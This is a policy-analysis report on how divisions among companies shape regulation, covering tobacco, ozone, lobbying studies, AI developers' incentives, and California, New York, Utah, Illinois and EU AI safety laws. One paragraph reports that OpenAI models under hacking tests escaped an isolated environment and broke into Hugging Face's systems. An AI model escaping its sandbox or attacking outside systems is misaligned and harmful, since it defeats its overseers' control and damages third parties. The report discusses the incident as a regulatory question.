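The case is evidence against the idea that governments need a leading producer's support to regulate. European governments already had public support, and the retailers' withdrawal made that support easier to use. The concession on grain suggests that united exporters could still influence the treaty's terms, even though they could not stop it.

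### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In June 2009 President Obama signed a law that gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, had supported the law, but its two main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, had not. Opponents nicknamed the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-known brand.

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes under its existing powers, and the tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies, five to four, in March 2000, when Philip Morris had just begun to say publicly that it would accept some federal regulation. If Philip Morris had only been hedging against the FDA, it could have dropped its support after winning the case. Instead, it kept asking Congress for a law for another nine years, including eight in which the Bush administration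 showed little interest in one.

Philip Morris was also under legal threat. In July 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion in damages against cigarette makers, although higher courts later threw the award out. The federal government was also suing the industry for racketeering. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, two public health researchers who studied the company's internal documents, concluded in 2005 that Philip Morris hoped regulation would repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price and political influence, and would improve its position in court. So the company did want a law, but partly because of the threat of litigation.

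The tobacco case gives less support to the claim that a split among firms produces regulation, because the largest company in the market had supported FDA regulation for most of a decade before it became law. In 2004 the Senate voted by a large majority to give the FDA authority over tobacco, but House negotiators had the measure removed from the final bill. In 2008 the House passed a similar bill, and the White House threatened a veto. Congress passed the law in 2009, by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate, after Democrats had won control of both Congress and the presidency.

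Philip Morris's support may still have made the law easier to pass, since members of Congress could vote for it without opposing the whole industry. It also divided the health campaigners. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the most prominent group behind the bill, had negotiated with Philip Morris over the bill's terms. Other campaigners thought a law acceptable to the company could not be worth having.

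The law's critics had good reason to expect that it would protect the market leader. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than well-known ones. It also required the FDA to review any tobacco product not on the market on 15 February 2007. A company could avoid the most demanding review by showing that its product was substantially equivalent to an older one, which is easier for companies with many older products.

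The law's effect on competition afterwards is less clear. Philip Morris had about half of the cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019. The first two new products that the FDA approved as substantially equivalent, in 2013, were Lorillard cigarettes. In 2015 Reynolds bought Lorillard for about $27 billion, which left two companies with more than four fifths of the market. Falling cigarette sales would have encouraged a merger in any case, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Philip Morris's stable share doesn't rule out an effect either, because the company might have lost customers without the law.

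The effect on some foreign competitors was much clearer. The law banned all flavoured cigarettes except menthol. The ban covered clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol cigarettes. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2012 that the United States had discriminated against imports. Lorillard, whose main brand was menthol, opposed the law but gained a great deal from the exception.

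A rule that protects a company from its existing rivals may do little to protect it from a new technology. Juul, the most serious new competitor, launched its electronic cigarette in 2015, a year before the FDA began regulating such products under the law. By late 2018 it dominated the American e-cigarette market. Philip Morris's parent company then paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, and later lost almost all of that investment.

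### Studies of many issues

Ozone, tobacco and modified crops are famous cases partly because governments acted. Researchers who choose famous cases will therefore miss times when companies quarrelled and governments did not act. Three larger studies reduce this problem, although none was designed to test the business conflict account.

Mark Smith's book on American business uses the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce between 1953 and 1996 to identify issues on which business was united. He found around 200, out of more than 2,000. He then compared how well business did on these issues in different years with the parties' strength in Congress, public opinion and the resources that companies put into politics. Business did better when the public trusted corporations more and when voters had elected more sympathetic politicians. It did no better when there were more corporate political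 action committees, which give money to candidates.

Smith's explanation is that the issues which unite business are also the ones voters notice. Differences in public attention could also mislead researchers about the effects of division. If companies tend to divide over obscure technical questions, they may do better on those questions because nobody else is watching, and division would then seem to help business.

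Swenson's criticism of the Medicare research also applies to Smith. The official positions of national business organisations can hide disagreement among their members, so some of the issues Smith counted as unifying may have united only the organisations' boards. That would make business's defeats on those issues less surprising.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They took a random sample of registered lobbyists and asked each one about a recent issue, so the study included many disputes that never reached the news. They then identified the competing sides and compared their money, staff and allies.

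The side with more money won only about half the time. One reason is that large companies and trade associations often opposed each other or sided with groups that had very little money, so resources were more evenly matched than the totals suggested. This fits the neo-pluralist view of business. But on about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. Division among firms may offset some of the industry's financial advantage and still leave the government without a rule, because the side that wants change has to win at every stage. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories, so a wealthy industry can lose half of its current fights and still have policy largely in its favor.

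Having senior officials as allies helped a side far more than having more money. Companies may therefore matter mostly when a government is already trying to act. In the tobacco case, Philip Morris had supported the law for years before the president wanted it too.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studies when public attention makes a difference by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Such takeovers can cost thousands of jobs, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them. Legislators know much less about the subject than managers do and tend to defer to them. Culpepper finds that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. They had much more trouble over executive pay, which makes headlines.

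His study covers one area of policy in four rich countries, and takeover rules are very different from safety rules. Still, his explanation suggests that a split among firms might have the most influence on issues that are neither prominent nor very obscure. If legislators defer to an industry because only its managers understand the subject, a well-informed company that disagrees gives them a reason to stop deferring. They need such a company's help less on a prominent issue, since voters are already pushing them to act. On a very obscure issue, a split may not matter because nobody in government has proposed a rule.

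These results suggest that a split among firms matters most when public concern has made a government willing to act but officials still have to settle technical terms that few voters follow. The later revisions of the ozone treaty fit this description. The three larger studies are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because none of them compares similar rules under similar public pressure with and without the support of a leading firm.

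Division among firms is neither necessary for regulation nor enough to produce it. Governments concluded the Cartagena Protocol without the support of a leading biotechnology company, and American tobacco bills failed for years even though the market leader supported them. The cases better support the more modest claim that division can affect how soon a willing government acts and what terms it accepts.

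## How do AI developers' interests differ from those of chemical and oil companies?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have less to lose from most safety rules than coal companies have from climate policy. They also have less to gain than DuPont had from the ozone treaty, because no developer has a safer product ready to replace the dangerous one. Developers find it harder to predict whom a rule will favour, since the company with the best model keeps changing and many competitors invest in, supply or buy from each other.

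| | CFC producers, late 1980s | Coal and oil companies | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer substitute | Other chemicals that the same companies could make | Solar and wind power, mostly from other companies | None; safety depends on how a company builds, tests and runs the same product |
| Revenue from the hazardous product | About 2% at DuPont | Nearly all at a coal company | Nearly all at a specialist laboratory, less at a diversified group |
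| How long a leader stays ahead | Years | Often decades, because reserves last | About seven weeks for a typical leading model |
| Harm to the companies themselves | Small, and DuPont at first denied the danger | Small in the short run, and many companies denied the danger | Possibly total, and some developers say so |
| Foreign competition | DuPont wanted European producers to face limits too | US senators objected that developing countries would escape limits | Developers and politicians warn that rules would help China |

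### A product without a substitute

When governments limited CFCs, DuPont could sell refrigerator makers another chemical. A safer AI model is usually the same kind of model with more testing, tighter limits on its use or less freedom to act on its own. A safety rule therefore adds costs or delays to a product the company keeps selling, rather than creating a new market as the ozone treaty did.

A friendly AI company also has a harder time proving that a rule is workable, because nobody can measure an AI model's safety as confidently as chemists could measure how much a CFC substitute damaged ozone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in October 2026 that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the acknowledgment appeared in the company's S-1, the document an American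 company files before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its business depends on its models. By the test that Colgan, Green and Hale apply to climate politics, a ban or a long pause would be "existential" for such a company, but a duty to report test results would not be. The same developer may therefore accept reporting rules, as DuPont accepted limits on CFCs, but oppose a pause, as coal companies have opposed climate policy.

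Rules on how developers do their research fall between these extremes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic also warns that models built this way could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. A limit on this kind of research would address that danger but also restrict the plan that Anthropic says its success depends on.

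### Leads that last weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for as long as four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

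These figures are for individual models, so a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own top model. Some of the changes in the lead are also tiny. In one edition of the index, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 0.3 points above OpenAI's own GPT-5 in October 2025, with a margin of error of several points.

AI developers can't count on staying ahead as DuPont did during the ozone talks of the late 1980s. If a law takes two years to pass and come into force, that is about 15 times as long as a typical AI developer's lead lasts. A developer that backs a rule because it would burden lagging competitors may have fallen behind them by the time the rule applies.

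Advantages such as money, safety staff and experience with regulators last longer than a technical lead, so it is safer for a developer to support rules that reward them. Uncertainty about who will lead may also help a government that proposes an even-handed rule, since a company that can't predict its position has less reason to demand terms that favour the leader.

Short leads make exemptions very important. Suppose a law required a 30-day outside review before each release. If every developer had to wait, they would all release a month later, in the same order. But if one strong competitor were exempt, a developer with a seven-week lead over it would lose more than half of that lead.

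### Developers in danger from their own product

DuPont and many oil companies at first disputed that their products were dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, told potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its managers and shareholders would be among the victims of such a catastrophe.

A securities filing is only modest evidence of what a company believes. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's list also includes the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing, which mentions existential risk only briefly.

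AI developers may not slow down without a law, even if they would suffer the harm themselves. Suppose a company is worth 100 and a catastrophe would destroy it. If it slows down alone, it loses customers worth 20 to competitors, and the chance of catastrophe falls by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the company. If all developers slow down together, it loses only 2, and the chance falls by four points, which is worth 4. The company would refuse to slow down alone but would prefer a rule that slowed everyone.

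Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggest that companies might take more account of safety risks in a market with few producers, because competition pushes them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. They expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, since training is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap. The 17 changes of lead suggest that the leading developers still face a lot of competition.

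### Rivalry with China

American developers can also argue that rules at home would give China the lead in a strategic technology. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google made versions of this argument in responses to the US government, which was preparing a national AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both statements appear in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal scholar's critique of the argument.

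AI developers can argue that strict American rules would help China get ahead. The US Senate made a similar objection in 1997 to a climate treaty that would exempt developing countries from emissions limits. The argument about China is more powerful because it concerns military security as well as jobs, and a legislator who fears AI may fear Chinese AI even more. Every American developer can use it, including one that supports a mild rule but opposes a stricter one, so it can reunite companies that disagree about details.

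Abiri replies that the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by avoiding regulation would last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

Epoch AI's figures only partly support Abiri. A particular advantage disappears quickly, as he says, but American developers have stayed ahead by producing new ones. In data running to December 2025, Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

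Based on these figures, a 30-day review before each release would cut a seven-month lead to about six months. The loss would grow with each new model only if the review also slowed research. A year-long halt in the United States alone would probably eliminate the lead. Rivalry with China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against most audits and reporting duties.

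On the second assumption, Abiri relies largely on research about environmental rules, including Porter and van der Linde's disputed claim that regulation can pay for itself. A review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato gives him firmer support, concluding that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. His argument requires only that regulation not slow innovation much, though AI rules may work differently from environmental ones. On the third, he argues that weak rules would also make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

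Governments would find it hard to apply to AI the trade measures that helped the ozone treaty, because customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs but not a download. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) sees a trade-off for companies and governments between arbitrage, where companies exploit some countries' more lenient rules, and fragmentation, where each country has different rules. He thinks this may lead countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, but that high stakes and conflicting interests will push many towards isolation.

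### Lines of division

One important division is between developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them, and closed developers, who keep the parameters secret and sell access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes warnings from some closed developers that users could strip the safeguards from open models, and that nobody could repair a fault in every copy. Defenders replied that open models limit the power of large technology companies.

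Closed developers' warnings about open-weight models are plausible, but they also suit those developers' commercial interests. In one online marketplace, the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative price and ability, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. If a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, closed developers could easily comply, but open-weight developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

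Many companies publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google publishes those of its Gemma models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are mostly open, sells its larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. A ban on open weights would hurt each of these companies, though probably much less than it would hurt a developer whose whole strategy is to publish.

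Specialist laboratories such as Anthropic also have different interests from diversified groups such as Google, which has a large advertising business. A delay to a new model hurts a specialist more because it has only its older models to sell in the meantime. A diversified group can wait more easily, but it has more assets for a court to seize and more products that a broad law would cover.

Other companies in the AI supply chain care less about which developer wins. Chip makers and cloud providers sell computing power to many developers, so they have little reason to support a rule that hurts one customer to help another, but they have reason to resist anything that reduces the total amount of training. Investors who own shares in several developers have similar interests, because a rule that helps one company usually lowers the industry's total profit.

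Businesses that use AI want cheap and reliable models, and they don't want to pay when a model goes wrong. In 2023 more than 160 executives, from companies including Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus, wrote to European legislators about the proposed AI Act. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), they warned of heavy compliance costs and disproportionate liability. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) argues that what a rule achieves can depend on how developers and their business customers respond to each other. For example, if developers pass the cost of audits on to their customers, those customers may oppose a rule that doesn't apply to them.

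### Competitors that need each other

These divisions are less clear because some of the companies have invested in others. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed examples. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Inflection. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic and also owns a competing laboratory. Nvidia, the chip maker, had backed Inflection, Cohere and Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

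A small shareholding changes an investor's interests only slightly. If a rule moved $100 million of profit from Google's models to a laboratory that Alphabet owned a tenth of, Alphabet would still lose $90 million. It might recover more if the laboratory spent some of its extra income on Google's computers.

Contracts for computing power can matter much more than shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, by 2029. SpaceXAI might win customers if a safety rule crippled Anthropic, but it could lose tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic's payments.

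The SpaceXAI contracts also give Anthropic a strong reason to resist any rule that would slow its growth, whatever its founders believe about the dangers. The contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. Its revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of that year. Anthropic may still be able to pay, because it has large cash reserves and its revenue had been growing very fast.

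Anthropic's partners have little formal control over it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the shares issued largely to strategic partners carry no votes except where the law requires them, and a company whose members are the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But a supplier can still influence a developer that depends on its computers, so a government should be careful about treating a developer and its main supplier as two independent sources on whether a rule is workable.

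### What different rules would do

Under licensing, developers would need official permission to train or release a powerful model. Large developers could handle the application process, and a licence might reassure their customers, but a regulator would control their release dates. New companies and open-weight developers would find permission hardest to get, and chip makers and cloud providers would lose some business with each refusal.

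Audits are mostly a fixed cost. An audit costing $20 million a year would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual sales. Such a cost helps a large company only if it keeps competitors out.

The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, shows that this concern is realistic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente, which found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that small companies bore a disproportionate share of the loss. Johnson and colleagues found that websites moved to large suppliers that could afford to comply. These studies measure costs in company accounts and leave out any gain in privacy, so we can't judge from them whether the law was worth having.

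Size thresholds can protect small companies from such costs, but the choice of threshold also affects competition between large ones. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded newcomer with few sales, and one based on the computing power used in training could miss an efficient competitor. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it calls speculative, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with almost the same score, took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover GPT-5 but not V4-Pro.

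The effect of a disclosure rule depends on who gets the information. A developer may not mind sending a confidential safety report to a regulator but object to publishing details that competitors can use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models competition between an established developer and a newcomer for a business customer. In this analysis, the established developer reveals less about its technology as the customer gains experience with its AI model, because disclosure would make it cheaper for the customer to adapt the newcomer's. Public disclosure can therefore help customers and newcomers but hurt the leader. Open-weight developers have already published their models' parameters, but they may be as reluctant as other developers to describe their training data.

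Liability sets developers against their business customers, because any damages one avoids may fall on the other. Strict liability would be especially hard on open-weight developers if it covered versions altered by other people. It may do little to change behaviour that risks the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be so large that no insurer would cover them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by IBTimes Australia. A law requiring insurance against such incidents could therefore amount to a ban.

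### What companies told governments

The European Commission consulted the public on AI rules between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Three political scientists analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. About 40% of the 505 came from companies or business associations. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements.

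Businesses called mandatory requirements important but wanted weaker rules than other groups did. After statistical adjustment, businesses rated the requirements 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 among academic institutions and 4.72 among campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations. On concern about AI, businesses averaged 3.92 and non-governmental organisations 4.60. The gap between business and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

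The researchers found no clear division between technology companies, which averaged 4.06 on the requirements, and other businesses, which averaged 4.22. This is weak evidence that the two groups agreed. Only about a quarter of the business respondents were technology companies, and the study did not separate AI developers from the others. The consultation also took place before the requirements were written, when it was easy to call them important, and more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

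*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from American federal agencies. Companies cited fewer sources than other groups did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Earlier researchers had warned of a different pattern, in which companies could gain an advantage over regulators by submitting large amounts of technical information.

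This doesn't show that companies have little influence, since a developer can rely on unpublished knowledge or arrange a private meeting. Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments alone are unlikely to give industry control over the information regulators receive. They counted sources and did not compare the rules different developers wanted, so neither study can confirm the divisions described above.

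### Commercial advantage or sincere concern

Some frontier developers have asked for regulation since at least 2023, when OpenAI did so. Sceptics think these companies want rules that would burden smaller and open-weight competitors. Evidence from data protection law makes this suspicion reasonable for licensing and for audits that apply to all developers. It is less convincing for rules that cover only the most capable models, because small companies would be exempt and the rules' supporters would have to comply. A frontier developer would then gain only if the rule burdened its closest competitors much more than itself, and they also have plenty of money and staff to comply with it.

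The other explanation is that these developers really fear what they are building and want a rule because they would lose ground to rivals if they acted alone. Anthropic's position fits this. Mowshowitz reports that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the earlier example, a sincerely worried company would do the same, but so would one that wanted credit for supporting a slowdown it never expected to happen.

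A company could have both motives, and its support for a mild rule is weak evidence of either. A better test is whether it supports rules that would hurt it at least as much as its competitors. A binding limit on using AI to develop AI would be such a rule for Anthropic. A rule that treated closed models as strictly as open models that could do the same damage would be one for any closed developer.

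The lead in AI changed 17 times in little more than two years, which allows a further test that was not possible in the chemical industry. Researchers could compare each developer's statements and lobbying before and after it lost the lead. A company that supports rules because it is ahead should support them less when a competitor overtakes it and more when it regains the lead, while one sincerely worried about safety should keep much the same position throughout. Researchers would also have to allow for longer-lasting advantages, such as a large compliance staff, which could keep a self-interested company's position just as steady.

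## What happened when AI developers disagreed over state and European safety laws?

Disagreement among AI developers influenced what several safety laws required, but there is little evidence that it determined whether any of them passed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict bill that Anthropic cautiously supported. A year later he signed a milder one, and New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. Leading developers split most clearly over outside evaluations in Massachusetts, which had apparently passed no law on the matter by late 2026. The European Union adopted rules for general-purpose models over the objections of Europe's best-known developers.

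| Measure | Main requirements | Developers for | Developers against | What bargaining changed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, outside audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Anthropic (cautiously), Elon Musk of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No new regulator, fewer lawsuits before harm occurs | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Anthropic | None of these by name; OpenAI preferred federal rules | Outside audits removed | In force since January 2026 |
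| RAISE Act, New York | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic, after changes | Mainly investors and trade groups | Limits on release removed, fines cut | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Protection from lawsuits over catastrophes | OpenAI | Anthropic | Unclear | Apparently not enacted |
| SB 315, Illinois | Published safety plans, yearly compliance audits | OpenAI, Anthropic | A start-up coalition and TechNet, a trade association | Rules for auditors added, start delayed | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
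| S.3228, Massachusetts | Outside risk evaluations every four months, compliance audits | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Senate added the evaluations | Apparently still in negotiation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Voluntary outside assessments, register of auditors | Anthropic, OpenAI | Trade associations (SB 813) | Legal protection for assessed developers removed | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for most models, safety testing for the most powerful | None prominent | Mistral, Aleph Alpha; large American firms in private | Strictest duties limited to the most powerful models | Duties apply since August 2025 |
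| EU Code of Practice | Detailed ways to comply with the Act | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral; xAI in part | Meta | Discrimination became an optional risk to assess | Published July 2025 |

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The final version required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. If a developer broke these rules and people got hurt, the state's attorney general could sue.

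OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that regulating frontier models was a job for the federal government. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from publishing open-weight models, since the original developer can't control what others do with them.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It objected to creating a new state regulator and to allowing lawsuits against developers whose safety practices looked poor but had not yet hurt anyone. In August legislators dropped the regulator and limited those lawsuits. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill.

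Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Hill reports that several California Democrats in Congress, members of Newsom's own party, had also voiced concerns about it.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they plan to limit catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2025). Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The most detailed duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

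Stronger support from developers explains little of the difference. Anthropic was the main developer in favour both times, although it endorsed SB 53 without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047. The opposition changed more. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align California's rules with federal and international ones, but the letter did not mention SB 53 (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI once fought, which is probably too strong. When Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", provided California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

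SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them, but it doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

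Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener designed SB 53 to win Newsom's support. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same limitation, so that objection does not explain why he signed it. SB 53 required much less of the companies it covered, which was probably more important to his decision.

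Other events made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53. After the veto he had asked a group of experts to advise him, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, so he could present the bill as carrying out his own panel's advice. Congress had also failed that summer to stop states from regulating AI.

We can't fully separate these explanations with only two bills to compare, because the milder bill also gave companies less to oppose. But developers were already visibly split in 2024, and SB 1047 still did not become law, even though legislators had weakened it partly to satisfy Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Newsom signed it, when most of the bill's terms had already been settled.

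In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable to laws of this kind, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

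OpenAI asked California on 22 August 2026 to strengthen the law. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the state to "expand safeguards" with clearer duties to monitor models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the request to the Hugging Face attack.

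This could be a sincere change of mind, since the company had just seen what its models could do. But OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring, Diario TI reports, so the proposed duties would burden it less than they would a competitor that had not. California's legislative session was also due to end nine days later, which left almost no time to amend the law that year. The request is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept if a strict amendment were close to passing.

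### New York follows California, and Utah doesn't

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The act's original text was closer to SB 1047 and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

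No leading developer had championed the bill. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, thought it was too broad and worried about large fines for minor technical violations. Investors and trade groups also opposed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 2025 to sign the act, after its sponsors had agreed to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. The changes removed the restriction on releasing risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

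Disagreement among developers seems to have mattered little here. New York's legislature acted without an important corporate ally, and the governor then removed most of what went beyond California's law. Developers that already had to obey SB 53 could accept a second law that required nearly the same things. California's milder standard spread and displaced a stricter one, the reverse of Vogel's California effect.

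The Trump administration opposed a similar bill in Utah. HB 286, a Republican bill, used the same 10²⁶ threshold and also placed its heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, for popular chatbots that children might use, have a plan to protect those children. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

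Utah's HB 286 was a modest bill that resembled the laws passed in California and New York, but it failed. The White House objected to it, and the president's party controlled the state.

### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April 2026. Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill. It would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes such as mass deaths, provided they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought developers should remain accountable for such harm.

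Like the original carbon tax plan backed by Exxon, the bill combined a new obligation with protection from lawsuits. For OpenAI, publishing reports would have been a small burden compared with the benefit of immunity from a claim that could bankrupt it. Anthropic would have received the same protection, so its opposition is better evidence of sincere concern than its support for a disclosure rule would be. But Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors may want courts to be able to punish the careless ones.

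SB 3444, which would have protected companies from lawsuits over mass deaths, apparently did not become law. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists annual audits among the new state obligations for Illinois but no such protection. Anthropic's opposition may have helped defeat the bill, since legislators could no longer treat it as something every frontier developer needed. But a bill with that protection would probably have had other strong opponents.

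Within weeks the two companies supported the same bill. SB 315, which legislators announced on 13 May, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire independent auditors. Both companies testified for it, and the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The governor signed it in July.

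Other parts of the industry opposed the law. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak for now, because a company that small is very unlikely to reach the law's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Kudon also argued that the law could eventually cover companies that adapt other developers' models, and that $500 million would become less impressive as AI companies grew. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments about safety without established national standards.

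Legislators answered some of these complaints. They specified who could conduct an audit and what it should cover, and added protection for companies' confidential information. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, required disclosure statements and fees from large developers, and made clear that the law created no civil liability. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a safety group called Secure AI were among those who asked for changes. So a developer that supported the law influenced its final text, but the published accounts do not show which changes Anthropic obtained.

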